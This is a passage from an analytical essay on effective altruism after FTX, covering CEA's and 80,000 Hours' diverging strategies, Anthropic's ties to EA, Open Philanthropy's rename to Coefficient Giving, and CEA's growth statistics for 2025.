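| Replace one of CEA's three yearly conferences with one on existential risk or AI risk | 7 to 9 |
| Have Open Philanthropy fund promising AI safety community building generously | 7 to 9, and one neutral |
| Avoid big media campaigns about EA itself | 6 to 8, and one 4 |
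| Stop funding organisers of EA groups | 1 to 3, and one 5 |
| Stop using the term "effective altruism" | 0 to 3 |
| How badly did FTX and related events damage the EA brand? (5 is moderate, 10 catastrophic) | 3 to 6, averaging 4.5 |

Almost all of the eight wanted a moderate shift towards particular causes, and none wanted to abandon EA outreach. They disagreed more about labels. Three wanted CEA to run only conferences on particular causes, and three wanted to rename the EA Forum. Six thought a significant part of EA outreach problematically understated how much it was motivated by concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

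The group could not make decisions for the organisations involved. Open Philanthropy's longtermist team expected to spend proportionally more on recruiting for particular causes, but it had already started moving that way. Claire Zabel, who led the team, had argued in June 2022 that recruiters should say more about existential risk and less about EA and longtermism. That was five months before FTX went bankrupt, so the collapse cannot have been the original reason for the change. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, quotes Zabel's argument and thinks the collapse and the boom in AI then sped up the change.

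Eight people from major funders and central organisations were also a narrow group to consult. An organiser at EA NYC, the New York group, pointed out that local staff see how people respond to both kinds of outreach. The organiser feared that funders would replace experienced regional groups with new single-cause ones, when the existing groups could have run the new programmes.

### CEA's commitment to principles

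CEA's board was open to a different direction when it looked for a new chief executive. Robinson, who took the job in February 2024, decided against one. Robinson (2024), in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, named four principles that CEA would promote above any cause:

- Scope sensitivity: saving a thousand lives matters much more than saving ten.
- Scout mindset: people should try to find out what is true instead of defending their own ideas.
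- Impartiality: help should go to those who need it most, including people far away, animals and future generations.
- Recognition of tradeoffs: time and money are limited, so people have to set priorities.

Some causes still received more attention than others. At the main EA conferences in 2023, a third of the main-stage content covered subjects common to all causes. Existential risk took up 64% of the rest, or about 43% of all main-stage content, while global health took up 21% of the rest and animal welfare 15%. Robinson expected AI safety to continue receiving the most attention.

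CEA's funding was one reason. Most of it came from the Open Philanthropy team that works on global catastrophic risks, and Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. He also worried about an echo chamber in which CEA could use a survey of EA leaders to justify concentrating on existential risk, then invite more people from that field to the next leaders' meeting, where they would answer the next survey.

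Robinson and Howie (2025), in *Stewardship*, set out the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) strategy for 2025 and 2026. They ruled out closing, breaking up or renaming CEA, or turning it into an AI organisation. They planned to increase the number of people involved in EA, improve its reputation and reduce its dependence on one funder. FTX was central to their reasoning. They thought EA had spent more than two years on the defensive and that growth would be strong evidence of recovery. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*, a later progress report, describes the strategy as a response to the risk that decline after FTX would lead to further decline.

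The scandal therefore explains why CEA prioritized growth and reputation, but not why it preferred general principles to AI. Robinson listed scandals as one argument against a broad movement, because misconduct by someone in AI safety could harm the credibility of people campaigning for animals.

### 80,000 Hours' turn to AI

Eight days before CEA published its strategy, 80,000 Hours announced a much narrower one. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) explained that the organization would focus on helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a skilled person.

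80,000 Hours had ranked AI risk as the most pressing problem since 2016. By 2025 it thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Few people were working on the risks, and governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for the technology. 80,000 Hours did not mention FTX or any other scandal as a reason for focusing on AI.

The organisation kept its old articles online and still listed jobs in other causes on its job board, though it set a higher bar for them. It planned little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. Work on pandemics could still qualify if advanced AI made pandemics more dangerous, because the organisation judged projects by how much they would help AI go well rather than how closely they concerned AI.

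One reader wanted 80,000 Hours to put the AI work under a new name and keep a smaller version of the general careers service, because a new organisation would struggle to replace thirteen years of public trust and search visibility. A staff member replied that a second website was still possible, but that 80,000 Hours would still have to decide how to use its existing staff and website. The existing site, the staff member said, did not convey how urgent the organisation thought AI was. Another reader, untanglerfish, proposed that 80,000 Hours publicly commit to returning to a broad focus if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level. 80,000 Hours planned to identify signs that its strategy was failing, but the announcement did not set a threshold.

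The scandals could have influenced the decision even though the announcement did not mention them. Niel Bowerman, who co-wrote it, had been in the 2023 working group, and 80,000 Hours had reason to regret promoting Bankman-Fried. But the organisation had ranked AI first for six years before the collapse, and its forecast timelines for AI had since become much shorter, which is enough to explain the change.

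### The case for recruiting to principles

One argument for general principles is that if nobody knows which problem will matter most in ten years, a movement needs people who can change their priorities. Robinson attributes EA's early work on pandemics and AI safety, and its campaigns for farmed animals, to this flexibility. 80,000 Hours accepts that it may be wrong, but says that people who want to do good have to make bets. Someone who waits for certainty about AI could miss the period when their work would help most.

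Robinson also argues that people with different causes learn from one another. AI safety advocates have asked animal welfare campaigners for advice on regulation and on persuading companies to adopt voluntary standards. Robinson himself used to dismiss AI safety as a delusion of privileged people in technology, and a friend spent years failing to interest him in it. He took a job at Open Philanthropy because it looked for the best ways to help others, and began to take AI seriously only after long conversations with colleagues who shared his principles.

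Survey answers suggest that others also joined for the principles. In a 2023 supplement to the EA Survey (Jamie E and Moss 2024, *EA Survey*), respondents tended to say that EA's ideas mattered more to them than its causes. But when asked whether they would have joined if EA had not been significantly involved in the causes that interested them most, 57.2% thought it at least probable and 31.5% thought they more likely would not have. EA would probably have lost many members if it had offered its principles without those causes. The survey also did not cover people who were never interested in EA, including those who might have responded to a direct appeal about AI.

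A third premise is that a broad movement can survive a mistake about one cause. If AI progress stalled, a group recruited only for AI safety would have less to do, while people trained to compare problems could switch to another one. Robinson adds that even if AI were made safe, other problems could remain, such as how to govern society after AGI or how to treat AI systems that might have feelings.

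A broad movement spreads its risk across causes, but FTX showed that one scandal can affect all of them. The movement is also less resilient than it looks if most of its community-building money comes from one team with a strong interest in catastrophic risks. CEA's plan to find more donors would reduce that dependence, but not the causes' shared exposure to scandal.

### The case for recruiting to AI safety

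Urgency is the main argument on the other side. A person who spends a year comparing causes before starting on AI risk loses a fifth of the available time if AGI arrives in five years. However, forecasts of early AGI also weaken the case for recruiting students to AI safety. MacAskill assumed in 2025 that a typical student member was 20 and needed three years to contribute much, which would leave little time before 2030. Kairos' estimate of five to nine months makes this less of a problem, but it applies only to its best participants.

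Direct recruitment is also more honest if the recruiter mainly wants people to work on AI. Binksmith, who works at 80,000 Hours, hoped the new focus would make clearer which problems the organisation considers most pressing. Even *Why EA community building*, a defence of EA outreach from CEA's groups team, accepts that talking directly about AI safety is the most straightforward way to get people to work on it. Defenders of principles can reply that they really do want newcomers to reach their own conclusions. That is a good answer from an organiser who would be pleased to see a member choose animal welfare, but not from one who would count that choice as a failure.

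AI-focused recruiting can also reach people whom EA does not. *AI safety university groups* describes reading groups that attracted many students whom general EA outreach would have missed. 80,000 Hours hoped to appeal to older people and to those already interested in AI. Jeyapragasam had also cited EA's damaged reputation, but put more weight on the appeal of the subject.

The best reply is that a larger field may do less good if its new members have little idea what they are trying to achieve. Koehler, who runs 80,000 Hours' website, worries that people will take any job with "AI safety" in its name without asking whether it reduces the risk. *AI safety field building vs EA CB* favours AI recruitment but concedes that AI safety groups had put less emphasis on careful reasoning.

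MacAskill goes further and argues that people with an EA outlook tend to do more valuable AI safety work than others. He could not discuss many of his examples in public, so he relied partly on a list of leading researchers with ties to EA. The list is weak evidence because EA was for years one of the main routes into the field, so many leading researchers would have such ties even if EA ideas had not improved their work.

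### Whether the turn to AI closes the question

*The soul of EA is in trouble*, by Matt Reardon, was the most direct criticism of the change. Reardon thought 80,000 Hours was treating the question of how to do the most good as settled and moving on to the details of AI. Comparing problems had been central to EA, and he thought people who stopped doing it could lose sight of their original purpose.

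Reardon described how this could happen. An organisation that wants influence takes up more conventional AI issues and avoids moral language, intending to use its influence later to prevent a catastrophe. By then its staff may care more about the conventional issues. A reader suggested that the plan could also fail because the organisation never decides that it has enough influence, or because its staff start pursuing whatever earns them status outside EA.

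Reardon's evidence was mostly anecdotal. He had met people who had finished an AI safety course apparently unaware of existential risk. He also described a retreat, which he said he had fictionalised, where few people were vegetarian and a talk about giving away one's income fell flat. He did not think EA was in crisis, and he accepted that some organisations were right to drop its language. He mentioned a wish to cut ties with the past after FTX as one possible motive.

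Koehler replied that "the analysis, as you say, is not done". 80,000 Hours had always needed a practical target that stood in for doing good. It used to count career changes in any promising area, and now aimed for careers that help AGI go well. Bowerman, by then its chief executive, had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, including coups carried out with AI, the rights of digital minds and AI systems that escape human control. The website team still tried to teach EA ways of thinking, although Koehler expected this to complicate the site and lose some readers.

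Her reply answers the claim that 80,000 Hours had stopped asking questions, and its ranking since 2016 shows that the priority on AI was not new. But the range of questions did narrow. An organisation that does almost no research on careers outside AI is unlikely to discover that one of them has become more important, unless someone else does the work. Koehler also expected 80,000 Hours to contribute at least slightly less to EA's growth, and had dropped a planned update of its article on building the movement.

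A commitment to principles does not guarantee open inquiry either. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026), who ran CEA's grants for community builders from 2018 to 2021, writes that CEA judged those grants largely by whether group members took jobs it considered promising. Organisers who gave career advice could therefore lose funding if their members chose something else. hbesceli thinks CEA's later emphasis on growth creates similar pressure, because people who already agree with EA's usual conclusions are the easiest to recruit.

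hbesceli gave FTX more weight than Reardon did. CEA's strategy dealt mainly with damage to EA's brand, which better communication might repair. hbesceli thought the deeper damage was to members' trust, and that some of the distrust was justified because EA leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried. In hbesceli's view, restoring that trust would require better governance and more openness. The surveys support this distinction, since members lost more confidence in organisations and leaders than in EA's principles.

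The head of CEA's growth work answered that questions only help if someone acts on them, and that CEA needs to measure action even though doing so might distort it. One reader compared EA to science teaching, where a teacher can explain established results and still encourage doubt. Another objected that EA's conclusions about AI are much less well established than those of cell biology. That objection seems right, but it is a reason to teach the conclusions with less confidence, which CEA could do while still growing.

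### MacAskill's third way

By October 2025, some people in AI safety regarded EA as a movement that had served its purpose, while others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. MacAskill thought both sides had become too narrow. He proposed that EA keep its existing causes but make the transition to a society with AGI a major part of its identity. He had in mind neglected subjects such as the character and welfare of AI systems, their power to persuade people, the concentration of human power, and the governance of space.

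His rough targets were large:

| Part of EA | Share MacAskill proposed |
|---|---|
| Course material on causes beyond AI safety, pandemics, animals and global health | 30% or more |
| Public online debate about the transition to a society with AGI | About 50% |
| People working mainly on causes outside the established ones | About 15%, rising to 30% or more |

MacAskill supports principles-first community building, but suspects that people sometimes use the phrase as cover for keeping the same causes. He argues that people who follow EA principles should change their work if the world changes. He also thinks the shift away from EA outreach has gone too far. He would like universities to have both an EA group and an AI safety group where possible, with shared events.

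He believes that FTX's collapse made EA's central organisations too cautious and preoccupied with the movement's image, which discouraged people from discussing new ideas and failed to improve EA's reputation. He thinks EA will be controversial anyway, so he would prefer its members to argue openly for what they believe. This conflicts with CEA's emphasis on improving the brand, though Robinson also wanted more people to speak publicly for EA.

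NickLaing, a Forum user, replied that a movement can do a great deal of good without constantly finding new causes. He pointed out that GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill agreed that this was an achievement, but thought EA would still lose much of its potential impact if it chose the wrong priorities. He also acknowledged that most of the new fields have few organisations to employ anyone. For the next few years, many people persuaded by his argument would have to work on something else.

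### What members prioritised in 2024

The 2024 EA Survey closed before 80,000 Hours announced its change, so it shows what members thought before the argument became more public. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, analysed about 1,850 responses:

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
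| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

AI risk and global health had also been the two highest-rated causes in 2022. Ratings of AI risk and animal welfare had risen steadily since the survey first included them, while ratings of most other causes had fallen since 2020. The scandals cannot have started the rise in support for AI work, which began years earlier.

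Members did not want EA to focus mainly on AI. When asked how to divide its resources, they gave an average of 36.6% to helping people in the near term, 35.0% to longtermist causes (which included AI and other catastrophic risks) and 24.3% to animals. Highly engaged members gave more to longtermist causes than less engaged members did (38.9% against 29.7%), though still less than half, and gave less to near-term human causes (29.6% against 45.8%).

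They also tended to agree that they had learned a lot from effective altruists with different priorities, which somewhat supports Robinson's argument. But like the satisfaction ratings, these results largely exclude people who had left EA, so they probably understate support for an AI focus among everyone EA had recruited. CEA did not treat the results as instructions. Robinson regards the community as CEA's team, not its customers, and thinks some members have considered the choice between causes much more carefully than others.

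## Avoiding the effective altruism name, 2023 to 2026

People can avoid the EA label while still working on EA's causes and following its principles. In the follow-up survey of late 2023, 31% of respondents reported avoiding the label, and 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA. In December 2022, 38% had said the FTX collapse made them less likely to associate with EA.

The earlier question, which produced the 38% figure, was about what people were inclined to do, and the later one, which produced the 31% figure, was about what they had done, so the difference does not show a fall.

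Dropping the name does not seem to have been a first step towards leaving. Most of the other changes tended to occur together. For example, people who had stopped going to events were also more likely to have stopped donating. People who had dropped the name were more likely to have paused promotion too, but somewhat less likely to report any of the other changes. One reader of the results expected the silence to pass, comparing it to how cryptocurrency promoters go quiet when prices are low and start again when prices recover. The survey was conducted too early to test this.

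Moss was unsure whether projects should avoid the name. They would do better without it if the collapse had tarnished it badly enough, but a newcomer who hears separately about "high-impact careers" and "existential security" may never learn that the two are connected.

### Four kinds of distance

Discussions of avoiding the effective altruism name often conflate four acts that can happen separately. A person can stop using the name but keep the ideas, or can deny or play down a connection to effective altruism. An organisation can separate from another legally or financially, or change its own name.

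| Act | Example | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the word | A PauseAI campaigner, 2025 | PauseAI is a broad coalition that does not hold all of EA's beliefs |
| Playing down a tie | Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, 2025 | She does not identify with the term and thinks it outdated |
| Legal separation | 80,000 Hours leaves Effective Ventures, April 2025 | Effective Ventures wanted its projects to stop sharing legal risk, among other reasons |
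| Renaming | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving, November 2025 | It works with many donors, people confused it with other organisations, and "open" no longer fitted |

The PauseAI campaigner had mostly stopped identifying with EA but still explained the connection and endorsed EA's principles whenever anyone asked. 80,000 Hours continued to discuss effective altruism after becoming independent.

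Open Philanthropy's legal separation from GiveWell also predates the scandals. GiveWell (2017) dates it to June 2017, more than five years before FTX went bankrupt. The two have separate staff, finances and governing bodies, although Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures have continued to pay up to 20% of GiveWell's operating expenses. In other cases, people broke with the wrongdoer rather than with EA. *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* attributes the resignations to doubts about the legitimacy of FTX's business and does not renounce effective altruism.

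Press reports sometimes blur these differences. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "now distances himself" from EA, but the caption under his photograph says he "now denies any link". His own words, as other journalists have reported them, fit the first description much better.

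### Anthropic's ties to EA

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most disputed case. Dario Amodei's connection with EA is older than the company and almost as old as the movement. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that traces the connection to 2008, when Amodei became involved with GiveWell. In a 2010 guest post on GiveWell's blog, Amodei described choosing whether to give $10,000 to a charity that worked against tuberculosis in adults or one that vaccinated African children. He had leaned towards the tuberculosis charity because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times as bad as an infant's, though he later changed his mind.

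Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. He shared a house with Karnofsky and Christiano while he and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy on AI. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, married Karnofsky, and their 2017 wedding website described them both as excited about effective altruism. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who works on Claude's constitution, was the 67th person to sign the pledge and was once married to MacAskill.

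Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, three of EA's largest donors, were early investors in Anthropic. The company has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise significant control over it. One of the trust's three members in early 2025 was Robinson, the head of CEA. Another was a former managing director of GiveWell, and the third ran a charity that GiveWell had supported for years. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

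Anthropic remained connected to EA through people and money after its leaders had distanced themselves. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving EA's main funder for a job designing Claude's character. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo reported that charities were preparing for gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI staff, because both companies were about to go public and many AI researchers have ties to EA.

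### Whether Anthropic's statements were candid

In 2023, Dario Amodei told a *New York Times* podcast that he did not consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it".

The argument began with a 2025 *Wired* article. Daniela Amodei said she was not the expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that EA was "not a theme of the organization".

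Critics on the EA Forum disputed parts of Daniela Amodei's answer. They found it hard to believe that someone married to Karnofsky knew little about EA. They accepted that she might not identify with the term but rejected her claim that it was outdated, since organisations Karnofsky had helped to create were still closely associated with it. Some thought the remark belittled a movement that had helped her company. Nobody insisted that Anthropic call itself an EA organisation, and one critic would have been satisfied if she had said that many people there were motivated by EA principles. That critic was more worried that a company that was evasive about easily checked facts might also be evasive when more depended on its honesty.

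Her defenders offered several replies:

- In ordinary conversation, an answer like hers means only that the speaker would prefer to talk about something else.
- Journalists look for the most damaging quotation. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist thought the published remarks misleading in isolation. The employee described the company as far closer to EA than almost any other large company, though much further from it than an actual EA organisation.
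- A wedding website is private, and many people would think it unkind to quote one. Someone who recruits for EA organisations added that candidates had turned down leadership jobs because they did not want the Forum discussing their personal lives.

The last point is weaker when applied to the president of a leading AI company. The public has good reason to know which movements have influenced the people who run it. The critics were also comparing her public statement with an earlier one, not judging her marriage.

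Askell's answer is easier to defend than Daniela Amodei's. Askell acknowledged that she had effective altruists as colleagues, and she displays her pledge prominently on her website. Amodei's answer may contain no outright lie, since "the expert" could be modesty, but it would have misled a reader who knew nothing else. Her brother's 2023 answer was just as short but would not have misled that reader.

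### Whether distance protects both sides

Another defence of Anthropic is that keeping its distance from EA protects the movement as well as the company. Bankman-Fried talked about effective altruism constantly, which helped FTX's image. Some effective altruists were privately unhappy about this at the time, because any trouble at FTX would also hurt EA. Anthropic has never claimed to represent EA, so a scandal at the company should do the movement less damage. Charities have traditionally been wary of tying their names to large companies for the same reason.

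Critics replied that they did not mind Anthropic distancing itself from EA, but objected to the implication that there had never been much of a connection. They thought this made the speaker look shifty and EA look like something to be ashamed of. They would have preferred Anthropic to say that it had some overlap with EA and thought well of much of it, but did not use it as a guide.

Publicly distancing Anthropic from EA also leaves the financial tie between them in place. In the same discussion, one commenter estimated that people sympathetic to EA held Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Another pointed out that this creates a conflict of interest. EA researchers might go easy on Anthropic or be especially hard on OpenAI, and people who depend on donors with Anthropic shares might hesitate to criticise the company even if the donors would not mind. Outsiders can allow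 for the conflict only if they know about it, so playing down the tie makes the problem worse.

Outsiders still linked Anthropic and the Amodeis to EA despite this distance. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that Anthropic had been working to separate itself from EA, yet a political memo circulating in the White House that September named both Amodeis among the builders of the EA network. Shultz, a critic from outside the administration, thought the siblings were smart to distance themselves after the Bankman-Fried scandal but did not believe them. Both attacks relied on ties that were already public. Silence about EA did little to stop opponents who looked for those ties, though it may have reduced casual associations, which leave no record.

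### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

On 18 November 2025, EA's largest funder changed its name to Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) gives three main reasons for the change, and avoiding EA is not one of them.

The most important change was in whose money Open Philanthropy handled. For most of its history it had worked mainly as outside staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and many people thought the two were the same. It then began to raise money from others. A fund against lead poisoning collected over $125 million from a dozen partners, and another for economic growth had over $120 million. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025 before the year ended. It turned its internal programmes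 into funds that outside donors could join. The Chronicle of Philanthropy likewise described the change as formalising advice the organisation had been giving for two years.

People also mistook Open Philanthropy for other organisations. According to *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, an announcement for EA readers, some journalists had thought it was part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees that it came from the Open Society Foundations. Finally, the word "open" had become less accurate. When the organisation chose the name in 2014, it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but it became less transparent as it grew.

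The leadership team discussed the question in February 2025 and decided to look for a better name, but to keep the old one if it found nothing it loved. An agency then suggested "Coefficient", a number that multiplies the term next to it. The "co" refers to collaboration and the "efficient" to cost-effectiveness.

According to the announcement for EA readers, Coefficient Giving's relationship with EA would not change, and it would continue to fund CEA and similar organisations from two of its new funds.

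The name change is weak evidence that the organisation wanted to look less like part of EA. The old name did not mention effective altruism, and the new one, with its reference to efficiency, is if anything closer to EA's central idea. The growth in outside money is enough to explain the change, and a funder trying to hide its links to EA would be unlikely to confirm them on the EA Forum. An organisation that wants wealthy new donors could still have reasons to distance itself from EA, and might not publish them.

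Some readers there disliked the name because it sounded mathematical and clumsy. A long-standing effective altruist complained that the movement's organisations rename themselves too often, which costs money and wastes the recognition they have built up. Others defended the renaming of another organisation, Ambitious Impact, whose old name no longer described its work once it moved beyond starting charities.

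### The "FTX trauma" argument

Some people who work on EA causes call themselves "EA-adjacent", meaning close to the movement but not part of it. In 2025 members debated whether this was a kind of "FTX trauma". According to this argument, people whose lives had centred on EA felt responsible for a fraud they could not have prevented, wrongly assumed that everyone else held them responsible too, and hid their connection to protect themselves. This may have spared each of them some embarrassment, but it meant that the people who would have reflected best on EA were no longer publicly associated with it.

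A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 respected people have ties to EA, and someone asks each of them about it in public. Acknowledging the tie costs the speaker 3 points in awkward questions and lost standing. It also makes the name slightly more respectable, which is worth 0.1 points to every one of the 100. The numbers are invented. One person's result then depends on what the others do:

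| One person's choice | The other 99 hide their ties | The other 99 acknowledge theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the tie | −2.9 | +7.0 |
| Hides the tie | 0 | +9.9 |

Hiding leaves a person 2.9 points better off in either column. If everyone therefore hides, they all end with nothing, although they could each have had 7 points. Economists call this a collective action problem. It arises when the cost of speaking, *c*, is more than the benefit to the speaker, *b*, but less than the benefit to all *n* members together:

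*b* < *c* < *n* × *b*

In the example, 0.1 < 3 < 10. One participant in the Anthropic debate made the same point about money and recruits, arguing that if every organisation that draws on EA's donors and staff keeps quiet about what it gained, too few people will support EA.

The result depends on the assumption that speaking openly loses a person 3 points, which the trauma argument gives reason to doubt. If outsiders hardly care about EA, speaking does less harm than people fear. Hiding can also do harm when the truth is easy to find. Suppose that a person who hides is caught and loses 4 points. Someone who speaks while everyone else hides loses only 2.9, so speaking is better even for a person who cares nothing for the group. Hiding is then a mistake that people would stop making if they understood their own interests.

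Each version is probably true of some people. The Amodeis' ties to effective altruism are recorded in old blog posts and newspaper archives, so the Amodeis had little to gain by minimising them. A policy researcher whose only tie is a student course could keep quiet about it at no risk, and would gain little by mentioning it.

The harm from using the EA name also depends on the audience. Few Americans have heard of EA, but one participant guessed that up to 20% of people in the technology industry might have, and that most of those gave it little thought. Neel Nanda, the AI safety researcher, thought recognition was higher among people working on AI in Silicon Valley, and that many of them had a poor opinion of EA because of Bankman-Fried and the OpenAI board crisis. If Nanda is right, using the name hurts people in AI safety more than it hurts people who work on malaria.

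The example also assumes that every supporter who speaks up helps the group, and Bankman-Fried did not. Suppose a famous supporter adds 10 points to the group's total by praising EA, but has a 5% chance of causing a scandal that costs it 400:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10.5

The group would do better if this person said nothing, because with these numbers, speaking up does more harm than good whenever the chance of scandal is above about 2.4%. This is the best argument for Anthropic's reserve about effective altruism, but it holds only if silence keeps the public from connecting the two, and the events of 2026 make that doubtful.

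### When the name does not fit

Some people may avoid the name because they are not effective altruists. Many in EA consider it an open question whether anyone should try to build artificial general intelligence, while Anthropic and its investors have already decided to try. One participant thought this disagreement gave the company's staff a stronger reason to distance themselves from EA than FTX did. The strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes partly from people associated with EA.

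People may also drop the name because their beliefs have changed. One former member had put a lot into EA and learned from it, but now found few of its ideas worth crediting to it by name. Ranking charities by their results, for example, also happens outside EA. Critics of Anthropic accepted that people change their minds, but thought honesty required people to admit what they used to believe and, ideally, to explain what had changed.

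The label can also mislead listeners when it is technically correct. One participant compared using it to telling someone who has only met Mormons that you are a Christian, which a liberal Episcopalian might prefer not to do. Another person, who became interested in EA about two years after the collapse and agreed with many of its principles, had decided never to use the name in public. This person thought strangers would imagine someone who reads long blog posts and works in technology or finance, and would learn nothing about how the person chooses charities.

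People who want to be seen as impartial have a further reason to avoid the name. Listeners may discount a warning about AI from a declared effective altruist, just as they discount a baseball prediction from a known Yankees fan. This excuse is weaker than it looks, because if the speaker's ties have influenced the warning, the discount is fair and hiding those ties deprives listeners of useful information. Someone worried about being misunderstood can also use the name and say how far it applies.

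Some of this reluctance predates the collapse of FTX. Many effective altruists had long preferred to describe EA as a question rather than an identity, and one British member recalled that they and many others working on its causes avoided the label before 2020. Another had stopped promoting EA years before the collapse because they thought its leaders had responded feebly to a complaint about a popular blogger. An attendee at the New York conference of October 2026, quoted by eNCA, still called EA "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Without a survey from before November 2022 that asked the same question, nobody can tell how many of the 31% were reacting to the scandal.

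Asking people why they avoid the name would only partly reveal their reasons. One member who sometimes says "EA-adjacent" listed possible motives: thinking of real effective altruists as more committed, worrying about future jobs, wanting the other person to like them, and unconsciously tracking status. The member suspected that they might be telling themselves the choice was a strategy for AI safety when the main cause was that EA had become unfashionable.

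## Growth and political attacks, 2025 to 2026

Participation in CEA's programmes began to grow again in 2025, which gave people less reason to drop the EA name because the movement was unfashionable. In September 2026, officials in the Trump administration began attacking effective altruists for their beliefs about AI. The same month, an EA-linked charity announced that it had hired one of the people convicted over FTX, which revived the scandal.

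### How CEA counted its growth in 2025

CEA aimed to raise the number of people at each tier of its engagement funnel by 7.5% to 10% in 2025, and reported increases of 20% to 25%. It assigns people to tiers by what they did during the year. Reading three pages of EffectiveAltruism.org or logging in to the Forum puts someone in the first tier. Finishing a course or attending an EAGx conference puts them in the second, and attending EA Global, which is harder to get into, puts them in the third. CEA counts each person once per tier, and each tier's total includes everyone who qualifies for a higher tier.

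| Tier | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | 47,000 | 58,000 | +23% |
| Engaging repeatedly | 8,000 | 10,000 | +25% |
| Starting to act on EA principles | 3,900 | 4,900 | +26% |
| Making a significant contribution | about 2,250 | about 2,700 | +20% |

Each tier includes the people in the tiers above it, so growth at the top also raises the numbers below. Subtracting each tier from the one below it removes this effect. The number of people who only explored EA rose from 39,000 to 48,000 (23%), and the number who engaged repeatedly but went no further rose from 4,100 to 5,100 (24%). Growth was about equally fast at each stage.

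The figure for significant contributions is the least certain. CEA looks for people who recently used its programmes and now have obviously high-impact jobs, so it misses large donors and people in less obvious roles. Its data supplier also failed in November 2025, and the 20% figure relies on the trend from earlier months continuing.

### Recovered reputation or renewed outreach

CEA changed many of its programmes during 2025 and had the largest increases where it had added or promoted something. Its progress report, *Building sustainable momentum*, describes most of these changes.

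| Activity | 2024 | 2025 | Change | What CEA did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended an EA Summit | 409 | 1,095 | +168% | Held nine summits instead of three |
| Clicked on three or more listings on the opportunities board | 504 | 1,273 | +153% | Took over the board |
| Attended a virtual event | 1,230 | 2,630 | +114% | Launched a large online event, EA Connect |
| Finished an online course | 561 | 769 | +37% | Added a four-day career bootcamp |
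| Read three or more pages of EffectiveAltruism.org | 31,000 | 40,208 | +30% | Redesigned the site |
| Attended EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% | Sent more marketing emails |
| Clicked a link in the newsletter | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% | Improved the welcome emails |
| Attended an EAGx conference | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% | No major change reported |
| Logged in to the Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% | No major change reported |
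| Read at least 20 Forum posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% | No major change reported |

CEA reports that EAGx attendance grew 20%, but by its own counts it grew 13%. Total attendance at the summits nearly tripled because more of them were held, while average attendance per summit fell from about 136 to 122, so growth can depend heavily on the number of events. Use of the Forum, which relies on people choosing to come back, hardly grew. If EA's reputation had been the main thing keeping people away, and it had recovered, Forum use should have risen too.

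According to CEA, its efforts to improve EA's brand outside the community had not yet had much effect. It had planned to expand its communications team from one person to seven in 2025, but ended the year with three. It thinks the damage to EA's reputation made some applicants nervous about taking the jobs. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities found that people who knew of EA mostly liked it, about as much as they had a year before.

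The growth was not expensive either. CEA's spending rose by 0.4% like for like, and marketing and communications made up only 4% of the total. Marketing may still have mattered, because emails to people already on a list cost very little.

EA Netherlands, the Dutch national group, is a clearer case of growth through advertising. It hired two agencies and rebuilt its website, and the number of people finishing its introductory course rose from 36 in 2024 to 87 in 2025. Almost none of its applications came from Instagram in early 2024, but 57% to 73% did by the middle of 2025. The share of participants who had heard of EA but never engaged with its ideas rose from 41% to 64%.

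These newcomers knew the name and signed up anyway once they saw an advertisement, so a lack of outreach had evidently been keeping some willing people away. The result is weaker evidence of how many others the scandals had put off, because people who dislike EA don't click on its advertisements. Participants became less likely to recommend the course. Its net promoter score, the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics, fell from 62 in 2024 to 46 in 2025 and 38 in January 2026.

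There are some signs that members became more willing to be associated with EA. CEA reports better morale than in 2023 and 2024, and more offers to work with it on communications than it could accept. An April Fools' post mocking people who call themselves "EA-adjacent" became one of the Forum's most popular posts ever. One job candidate told CEA that she had been reluctant to put EA on her CV, but that the post made her embarrassed about her reluctance, and she applied. CEA had an interest in reporting such stories, and no survey shows how common the change was.

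### Whether EA was back to its 2022 size

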